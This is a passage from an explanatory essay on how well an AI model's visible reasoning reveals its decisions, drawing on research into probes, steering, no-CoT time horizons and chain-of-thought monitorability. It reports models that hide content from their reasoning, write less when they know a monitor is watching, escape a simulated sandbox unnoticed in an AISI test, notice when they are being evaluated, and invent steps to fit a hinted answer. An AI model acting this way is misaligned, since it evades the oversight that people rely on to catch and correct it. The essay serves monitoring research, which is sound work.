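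The effect of order also varies between models. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that LLaVA was much more sensitive than Qwen-VL to the order of answer and explanation. A developer might still prefer the answer first, because a simple program often could not extract the answer when Qwen-VL explained first. The model had wrapped its output in extra formatting or rejected all the options. Fine-tuning largely removed these errors.

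Developers can put the answer first for readers without making the model write it first. The model can write its reasoning and then its conclusion, which a program moves to the top, or it can reason in hidden text before filling in the record. According to Anthropic, its thinking mode helps because the model would otherwise compress intermediate work into the response or skip it. With thinking switched on, a correct verdict in the first field is not evidence of lookahead, because the model may have reached that verdict while thinking.

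Hidden reasoning may also be easier with Claude. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can make the model refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

### Separating the order from the format

If a model does worse in JSON than in free text, the order of the fields isn't necessarily to blame. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing, using JSON and three other formats. Their templates for maths problems put the reasoning before the answer, but the six open models still lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average across the maths, science and logic tests when the prompt merely asked for a format. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average.

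The open models recovered most of the loss when they first answered in free text and then converted the answer to the required format. JSON helped in one case where a model put the answer first without being told to. When the small open model Nemotron 3 Nano could choose its own layout for logic puzzles, it often began with a table of results and filled it in before working through the clues. A JSON record with a reasoning field prevented this, and accuracy rose by about 8 points.

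In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) varied the fields more directly, using 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths collection. One JSON schema had only an answer field, and another added a reasoning field.

| Model | Free text, step by step | JSON, answer only | JSON with one reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% |
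| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell 39 points when the JSON schema had no field for working. Adding one reasoning field restored it, so JSON itself did not cause the drop.

The other three models lost little or no accuracy, but they may not have solved the competition problems in a single forward pass. The prompt requested the format and no software enforced it, so a model could have written its working before the record. Another test makes this more likely for GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy dropped to 10 per cent when Fan forced it to reply with a function call, which allowed no free text before the structured data.

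Long schemas can also reduce accuracy by making replies run into the token limit. Haiku 4.5 scored 52.5 per cent with a detailed schema that asked for the known values, the approach and the steps before the final answer, compared with 88.7 per cent in free text. But 49 per cent of its replies with the schema reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and accuracy rose to 84.0 per cent when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. To measure the effect of order alone, researchers need to keep the fields the same and change only their positions.

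### The same fields in two orders

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) reports this kind of comparison on three open models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary autoregressive model. LLaDA-8B, the model from the tests on addition, is a masked diffusion model, so it can fill in blanks in any order. Dream-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers built it from the weights of an autoregressive one.

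One prompt asked for the reasoning and then the answer, while the other required the model to begin with "Answer:" and the number, then give the reasoning. The test problems came from GSM8K (school maths), Math500 (competition maths) and a new benchmark called ReasonOrderQA. Each of ReasonOrderQA's 1,000 problems has three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model must find the numbers and put them into a formula.

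Yu and colleagues call a model order-robust if its accuracy hardly changes when the answer comes first. They mainly report the relative loss,

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{reasoning first}} - A_{\text{answer first}}}{A_{\text{reasoning first}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy. Their summary gives a loss of up to 67 per cent for Qwen and at most 14 per cent for LLaDA. For Dream, they report 46 per cent on GSM8K, 16 per cent on ReasonOrderQA and 11 per cent on Math500. They suspect that Dream inherited its sensitivity to order from the autoregressive model. That is plausible, but Dream is the only model of its kind in the study, and it may differ from LLaDA in other ways that matter.

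The paper describes the figures as relative losses in some places and as gaps in accuracy in others. The detailed results for ReasonOrderQA are clearer, with relative losses of 68 per cent for Qwen and 17 per cent for LLaDA using its usual method. Both are slightly higher than the figures in the summary. The table also includes other rules for choosing which blank LLaDA fills next.

| Model and rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in points | Relative loss |
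|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 | 68.0% |
| LLaDA, most confident token first (usual method) | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 | 17.0% |
| LLaDA, largest lead over the second choice first | 74.7% | 60.0% | 14.7 | 19.7% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% | 5.9 | 9.8% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 | 26.3% |

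Qwen scored 23 points higher than LLaDA's usual method when it could reason first, and 28 points lower when it had to answer first. Qwen's 91.8 per cent is far above anything LLaDA achieved in either order. A developer who can choose the order is therefore better off using Qwen and putting the reasoning first. LLaDA is the better choice only if the answer has to come first and the model can't reason beforehand.

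A small relative loss can also mean that a model gains little from reasoning. The entropy rule, which fills in the token with the least uncertainty across all possible choices, had the smallest relative loss but was less accurate than the usual method in both orders.

LLaDA's advantage over Qwen in answer-first accuracy also depends on the problems. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored about 55 per cent in either order, while Qwen scored about 23 per cent when it answered first. On the harder Math500, the corresponding figures were about 20 and 15 per cent.

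### How a masked diffusion model fills in text

In these experiments, LLaDA started with 256 blank positions and filled them in 256 steps, one token per step. At each step, it worked as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and the whole row of tokens and blanks. Each position can attend to those on both sides.
2. It predicts a probability for every possible token at every blank.
3. It keeps the prediction in which it has the most confidence and turns the others back into blanks.

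The confidence at position *j* and step *t* is the probability of the most likely token there,

$$c_j^{(t)} = \max_{v}\; p_\theta(x_j = v \mid \mathbf{x}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the partly filled text and *v* runs over the vocabulary. If the network is unsure of the answer, it can leave that position blank and fill in part of the explanation first. The next steps can then use that part of the explanation, even though it stands after the answer on the page. Once the model has kept a token, however, later steps can't correct it.

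ReasonOrderQA has four levels of difficulty. For prompts that asked for the answer first, Yu and colleagues recorded the average step at which the answer was complete.

| Formula | Share of problems | Answer in place, by confidence | Answer in place, left to right | Accuracy, by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 24% | step 10 | step 10 | about 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 39% | step 13 | step 10 | about 55% |
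| (X + Y) × Z | 26% | step 63 | step 12 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 11% | step 203 | step 13 | 1 of 109 correct |

The model's average confidence in the answer tokens fell as the formulas got harder, from about 0.99 for the easiest to about 0.55 for the hardest, so it filled in the harder answers later. The differences were smaller on Math500, where answers were in place at about step 49 for the easiest problems and step 72 for the hardest.

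### Does the model really reason first?

Yu and colleagues conclude that LLaDA is robust because it fills in the easier reasoning before it commits to a harder answer. The results for (X + Y) × Z support this. The network predicts every blank at every step, so the researchers could also track its best guess for the answer. About 25 per cent of the guesses were right at step 20 and about 35 per cent at the end. The guesses kept improving after the model had identified the numbers in the passage.

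But this explanation hardly applies to the two easiest formulas, which make up 63 per cent of the benchmark. For X + Y + Z, the answer was in place at step 10, as early as it was when the model had to write from left to right. The model had written only about ten tokens by then, including the answer itself, which left little room for written working, yet nearly all these answers were correct. LLaDA must have found and added the three numbers mainly in its hidden states, so these cases are evidence of hidden computation rather than of reasoning written in a different order.

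Waiting until step 203 didn't help with the hardest formula, as all but one of the answers were wrong. A late answer reflects the model's uncertainty rather than progress toward the right number. Even for (X + Y) × Z, correct answers were in place at about step 30 on average, earlier than the overall average of 63.

The comparison with left-to-right filling is a better test because both methods use the same network. When the answer came first, filling by confidence was about 10 points more accurate than filling from left to right. But it was also 5 points more accurate when the reasoning came first and there was no need to delay the answer. So only about half of the 10 points can be due to answering later.

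LLaDA scored 47.2 per cent with the answer first even when it had to write from left to right, compared with Qwen's 29.4 per cent. Yu and colleagues point out that LLaDA still attended to positions on both sides. Most of the positions after the answer were blank when it wrote the answer, so they held no written working, but the network could use their hidden states for extra computation. LLaDA may also have learned to do more of this task without working. The two models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to design.

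The study found that order robustness weakens under two conditions, one of which is that the answer and the reasoning are about equally difficult. For X + Y − Z, the model was confident enough to fix its answer at about step 13, and accuracy stayed at about 55 per cent from step 20 onwards. Confidence is a poor indicator of correctness in such cases, as it was when the same model wrote wrong digits before the carries they depended on.

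The other condition is a large number of blanks. LLaDA's maximum output length has to be set in advance. With 64 blanks, its predictions for the numbers hidden in the passage were nearly all correct within 4 to 11 steps, depending on the formula. With 256 blanks, this took between 20 and 87 steps, and the accuracy of the answers stopped improving earlier. Hard problems need more blanks for longer reasoning, but the extra blanks make it harder for the model to choose a good order.

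### How much work fits before the first answer token

To measure how much work an autoregressive model can do before giving an immediate answer, researchers can count arithmetic operations or links in a graph, but these counts are hard to compare across tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, uses human working time instead. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought. The paper tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026).

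A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already used this measure for models that reason in text. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve that relates a model's success to the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

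The numbers *a* and *b* describe the model, and the probability is one half when $\log t = a/b$. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the questions that take a person 30 seconds and 20 per cent of those that take 18 minutes. Its horizon on this curve is 3 minutes, because 3 minutes is six times 30 seconds and a sixth of 18 minutes.

The study used 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-relevant questions. Ward and colleagues adapted the prompt to each benchmark and restricted the output format so that the models wrote no reasoning before the answer.

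The human times are for a person with a calculator, pen and paper, but no language model. The researchers had existing data for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for the rest after seeing examples of measured ones.

As a second measure of difficulty, the researchers used the number of tokens that o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, needed to solve each question. They ran it eight times on every question, took the shortest successful attempt, and left out questions it never solved. This measure doesn't depend on estimates of human speed, but it does depend on how concisely o3-mini reasons.

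GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. Across the models tested, the time horizon doubled every 373 days (95 per cent confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Measured in tokens, it doubled every 437 days (341 to 571 days). The trend changed little when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, removed any single model, or added tasks with longer outputs.

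The study extends an earlier version of this measurement, which Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, made in December 2025. METR's time horizon for software tasks, where models may reason in text, had doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in each forward pass.

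Tasks that take a person three minutes can require different numbers of hidden steps. A person may spend most of that time reading a long passage, which a transformer processes largely in parallel. Another question that takes a person just as long may require a chain of dependent steps, which is subject to the limit on serial steps in a forward pass. In the star-graph puzzles, for example, GPT-5.4 could search an arm of at most seven nodes without reasoning. Some of the benchmarks also test factual recall, where a model may immediately output what a person has to work out or look up. The time horizon is therefore an average over many kinds of work, and a model's limit on any one kind may be much lower or higher.

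Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what the models can do without visible reasoning. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so they may do worse on this test than they could with better prompts. Even meaningless tokens before the answer can help. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that some frontier models score up to 13 percentage points higher on synthetic tasks with such tokens.

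If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030, equivalent to about 3,700 and 12,000 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. Even at the slow end of the confidence interval, it would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030, which is why Ward and colleagues want AI companies to track it as a safety measure. These projections assume that developers keep improving what models can do in a forward pass at the same rate, even though most recent gains have come from written reasoning. The time horizon could also grow faster than projected if model designs changed, for instance if models ran their layers more times before each token.

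## Monitoring a model through its visible reasoning

If a model can do several minutes' worth of human work before its first answer token, it can also make a decision there, where nobody can read it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one advanced model now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving.

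How much a monitor can learn from a model's explanation depends partly on whether it comes before or after the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it. Reasoning written before the answer may have, but the model may also have computed the answer before writing any reasoning.

### When the explanation follows the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying a 1 did not match how it had added 36 and 59, but an explanation written after the answer can also be correct. It may describe the steps that the model's hidden states went through, or give a valid argument for an answer the model reached by a shortcut. In either case, the answer is already in the text and influences the explanation, whether or not the answer is right.

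*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measured how strongly models follow a stated answer. Garcia gave them school maths problems with a worked solution already filled in that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and asked for the final answer. Some solutions had errors in the steps, some had the wrong number in the last line, and some had both. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

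| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The last line mattered far more than the steps. A small model that has to check an answer it can see may just repeat that answer. Larger models may be much less susceptible: in a related test, Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong last line in only 1 of 100 cases.

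### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before they start to reason. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they trained probes on the hidden states at the colon to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning.

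They report the result as AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the figures for Gemma 2 9B:

| Question | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
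| Is a social action acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logic, where written reasoning helped most. Its AUC for logic ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models, compared with above 0.9 on most other tasks.

To check whether the models needed their reasoning, Cox and colleagues replaced it with "..." in cases the model had answered correctly. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in at most 20 per cent of cases, so the models didn't need the reasoning for most of these questions. But Gemma 2 9B changed its answer on 52 per cent of the sports questions, even though the probe had predicted its answers to them with an AUC of 0.956. A high AUC therefore doesn't mean that the model has finished computing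 the answer.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a version whose mistake implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though the probes had been almost perfectly accurate. The early answer seems to be a default that later text can change.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the direction the probe had found, at every position after the prompt. This changed many answers, more than equally strong steering in random directions did. But because the steering continued throughout the reasoning, this result doesn't establish that the hidden state at the colon determined the answer. In a reasoning model they also tested, neither kind of steering changed many answers.

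The steered texts show how visible reasoning can mislead a monitor. In one, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues use the term "confabulation" for inventing a false premise that supports the answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. To catch both kinds of error, a monitor would have to check the facts as well as the logic.

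### Decisions about actions

A model's decision to act may matter more to an overseer than its answer to a quiz question. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a search engine or a music player, before it starts to reason. They trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests. Before the first reasoning token, the probes had an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

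The prompt alone may explain part of this. In many examples, none of the available tools suits the request, and sometimes there are no tools at all. A probe that detects this mismatch can predict that the model won't call a tool, even if the model hasn't decided yet.

The probes' accuracy also dropped sharply about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 100 per cent by the end. In more than 80 per cent of cases, a probe decoded the same decision before the reasoning as at the end. In the other cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

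Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the requests, according to the paper's summary. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed it. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning covered the same facts but ended with "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and it called the tool.

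The strongest steering changed Qwen3-4B's decision in 26 to 62 per cent of cases with reasoning switched on, but only in 18 to 29 per cent with it off. If the reasoning only justified a decision that was already final, switching it off should have made little difference. The researchers applied the steering vector throughout the text, so longer reasoning probably gave it more chances to act. The result is consistent with the model forming an early leaning that the written reasoning can strengthen or reverse.

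Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar without any steering. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't easily compute such a cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the 4 in the hint and to the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a step that would produce it. This is backward planning, as with "rabbit" in the couplet, but here the resulting text looks like a calculation.

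### Easy questions and hard ones

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compared easy and hard questions in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used three ways to find out early which of several options a model would choose:

- A probe read the hidden states so far.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
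- Another language model read the reasoning so far and guessed where it was heading.

If the first two methods find the answer earlier than the third, the model has information about its answer that the text doesn't yet reveal. Goodfire calls such text "performative", but doesn't mean that the model intends to deceive.

On MMLU, a broad test largely of factual recall, the gap was wide. The probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the beginning, while the model reading the text matched their accuracy only later. On one history question, the probe was highly confident before the prompt ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. The forced answers are better evidence than the probe, because a probe could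 infer an answer that the model itself hasn't reached.

Goodfire also stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent. This saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy. On the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33 per cent with no loss of accuracy, so about a third of the text there came after the answer was settled.

### Answers that appear only near the end

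Other experiments found almost no sign of the answer until the model had nearly finished. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that they had taught to reason about these tasks.

One task was parity, where the model had to determine whether a given digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The smaller model counted the digits one by one in its reasoning. After each of the digits just before the last, the probe's probability for the correct answer was still around 50 per cent, the same as guessing, but after the last digit it was above 90 per cent. In another task, the model had to follow links to determine whether two points belonged to the same cycle. The answer became readable only when the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

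On simpler tasks, Xu and colleagues found early signs of the answer, which they attribute to rough pattern-matching. They also used such signals to let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on up to 16.2 per cent of questions, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.03.

Garcia's results support the same conclusion. While the models were writing their reasoning, probes detected early commitment to a final answer in less than 5 per cent of cases. Garcia also found a flaw in a common test of which reasoning steps matter, in which researchers corrupt part of the text and check whether the final answer changes. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the sentence stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The original test had mainly detected where the answer was written, and some earlier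 conclusions about which steps models rely on may have the same problem.

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement, if difficulty means how much work a task requires beyond a single forward pass. A model may recall a historical fact in one pass even when a person would find it hard. Counting digits is easy for a person with a pencil, but the models in this study did no better than chance at parity when they had to answer immediately. Difficulty also depends on the model. Goodfire found that larger models reached their answers to MMLU questions internally at an earlier point, while smaller ones used more of their written reasoning.

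How well a probe can predict the answer also depends on the kind of answer. On a yes-or-no question, the probe can beat chance if the hidden states lean even slightly towards "yes". On a maths problem, the hidden states would have to contain the right number. In parity, a single uncounted digit can reverse the answer, so a partial count doesn't help predict it.

An agent may need only one forward pass to decide whether to use a tool, but pages of reasoning to work out how. A monitor could therefore read an accurate record of how the agent carried out a task without finding the point at which it decided to do the task.

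### The argument that hard tasks need written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. One is necessity, meaning that a model can't do some tasks without writing down intermediate steps. The other is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Further training could remove that tendency, but a model that needs the text can't stop writing it without losing the ability to do the task.

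The argument from necessity has four steps:

1. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so a long chain of dependent steps has to go through written tokens.
2. Models learn from human text, so people can usually read those tokens.
3. Many of the most harmful things an AI system could do, such as a long campaign of sabotage, require long chains of steps.
4. A monitor that reads the text will therefore see some of the steps.

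The first step is well supported. Opaque serial depth limits how much serial computation a model can do in a single pass. The star-graph puzzles in *The Depth Ceiling* and the results on parity suggest that models fail well below that limit. The experiments on early decisions don't contradict this, because most of them used questions that the model could answer without reasoning.

But the amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down is growing. AISI measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, based on the estimated time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December results, gives a figure of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model AISI had previously tested reached about 6 minutes. At the one doubling a year that Ward and colleagues found for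 their broader set of tasks, such an increase would take nearly three years. The two measures use different tasks and different people, so the comparison is only approximate. Filler tokens can also add hidden capacity.

The second step depends on how developers train and build models. Reasoning in hidden states removes the readable text, and a model could learn to leave particular things out of its written reasoning. AISI tested this by telling models to omit specified content. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

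The third step has exceptions, since some harmful acts are short. An agent may need hardly any reasoning for acts such as approving a payment it should have refused or failing to mention a fault it has found.

The fourth step is the weakest. Even if a model has to write out much of its reasoning, it need not include the incriminating parts. Suppose a model deliberately leaves a security hole in a program. It may need pages of reasoning to make the program work, but all of that text could be innocent, because deciding to leave the hole takes very little computation. The model has to write some text that the monitor can read, but whether it mentions its purpose there may depend on habit. Hiding the purpose would be harder if the plan were complicated, for instance if the model had to work out which hole the reviewers would miss.

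### How researchers measure monitorability

Researchers can test directly whether a monitor detects what they are looking for. It can do so even when the visible reasoning isn't a faithful account of what caused the behaviour. For example, even if the decision to cheat came before the reasoning, the monitor can catch it when the model writes "I'll edit the test file".

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of monitorability evaluations of three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's behaviour. In a process test, the monitor has to identify how the model solved a problem. In an outcome-property test, it has to detect a property of the result. The paper reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring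 its actions and final answers alone.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, called g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of bad cases flagged} \times \text{share of good cases cleared}$$

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the bad cases and clears 90 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the good cases.

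OpenAI also studies chain-of-thought controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its reasoning in ways that make it harder to monitor. Researchers usually measure it by telling the model to follow a rule while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability was higher in larger models but fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the first stage. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that time.

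The outlook was worse by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability. It also found that models that start out better at predicting text do better without written reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The March and November results may differ because they cover different kinds of training.

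Both measures are only indirect evidence. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) notes that researchers have not established whether higher controllability makes models less monitorable in practice. A model that can reason in another language on request may never use that ability to evade a monitor.

Direct evaluations also show a decline in monitorability. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the main finding on this from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is that on OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged a similar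 decline in its Gemini 4 Argon.

### AISI's tests in 2026

AISI had warned of this in May, in a report based on 25 expert interviews. The announcement of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes it as a study of how oversight works now and how it could get worse. AISI then tracked several of the relevant properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

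The figures on maths and on omitting content come from this work. In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the least protected version, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose, reached 32 per cent.

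The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The experiment therefore measures what the model can do when told to escape, and gives little evidence of how often it would try.

The monitor in this experiment did not read any reasoning, so the result is not evidence against monitoring the chain of thought. It does suggest that an overseer who loses access to useful reasoning can't count on getting the same information from the actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which is consistent with the argument that difficult misbehaviour is harder to hide.

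Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told about a monitor. A high test score may therefore overstate how much a monitor would learn in ordinary use, or understate it if the model is less open when it suspects an observer.

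AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What an overseer can do

The simplest measure is to ask for reasoning before any commitment. In a record, the reasoning field should come before the verdict. An agent should give its reasoning before the tool call, because a call may have effects that no later explanation can undo. The reasoning can then influence the decision, and a monitor can step in before the agent acts. But this order doesn't guarantee that the reasoning has any influence. An overseer can test that on a sample of cases by removing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, as Cox and colleagues did. If it rarely changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning for those questions, and the text is weak evidence of how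 it decided.

An explanation that follows an answer is best treated as a claim to check. The two errors that Cox and colleagues found require checking separately whether the stated facts are true and whether the conclusion follows. Garcia's results suggest that the checker, especially if it is a small model, should first solve the problem without seeing the original answer. Numbers are easy to recalculate. In the travel-expenses example, a program can add up the receipts without using the model's explanation.

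Checking whether the reasoning matches the answer works better for maths problems than for everyday questions. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained a small Llama model to rely on hints such as "I think the answer is 1020". When the hint changed the model's answer to a maths problem, the answer contradicted the last written step in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent when the hint did not change it. For everyday questions, the researchers looked for answers that the reasoning never mentioned, and the difference was much smaller, at 26 and 7 per cent. Many arguments can support an answer to an everyday question, so the model could more easily write one that fitted the hint. Even in maths, Haiku's invented cosine passes this check because 5 × 0.8 is 4, and a reader would have to calculate the cosine to find the error.

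Overseers can also track what a model can do without written reasoning by running the tasks they worry about with reasoning switched off and comparing the results with ordinary runs. If a model can plan a certain kind of sabotage without writing anything, an innocent-looking chain of thought is little reassurance against it. The text is more likely to contain something useful when the model succeeds with reasoning and fails completely without it. As with the time horizons, such tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a model may underperform if it detects a test. The tests also have to be repeated for each new model, as the jump from 6 to 40 minutes suggests. Users of commercial products often can't run these comparisons fully because the provider hides the reasoning or doesn't let them switch it off.

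Probes can look for information that the text leaves out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on hidden states as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, then automated investigations, then a human response. Ferreira and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read text. They trained the probes and the fine-tuned text monitor on one set of problems and tested every monitor on problems from a different source. The table gives the AUC for detecting reliance on the hint in a model that wrote out its reasoning.

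| Monitor | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the text | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Language model fine-tuned to detect hints | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The probe was the best monitor in both columns, but its advantage in maths was small. For one of the models that reasoned in hidden states instead of text, the probe's AUC on the new everyday questions was only 0.53, hardly better than guessing. All these results come from a 1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to follow hints, so they may not carry over to large models or to natural misbehaviour.

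Probes also require examples of the behaviour to train on and access to the model's hidden states, which usually only the developer has. A probe may detect something in the prompt that correlates with the behaviour, as may have happened with the tool calls. If developers train a model against a probe, the training can remove the signal the probe detects without removing the behaviour. Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning carries the same risk.

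Developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. The researchers applied it to models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had shortened it or penalised text that a monitor flagged. The method restored much of the lost monitorability. In models without this damage, it also made safety-related behaviour easier to predict for monitors reading the text and for probes. This approach is more promising than relying on models to reason informatively by default, a tendency that other training may erode. But reasoning can predict an output without having caused it, so an overseer who wants to know why a model acted still has to check whether changing the reasoning changes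 the action.
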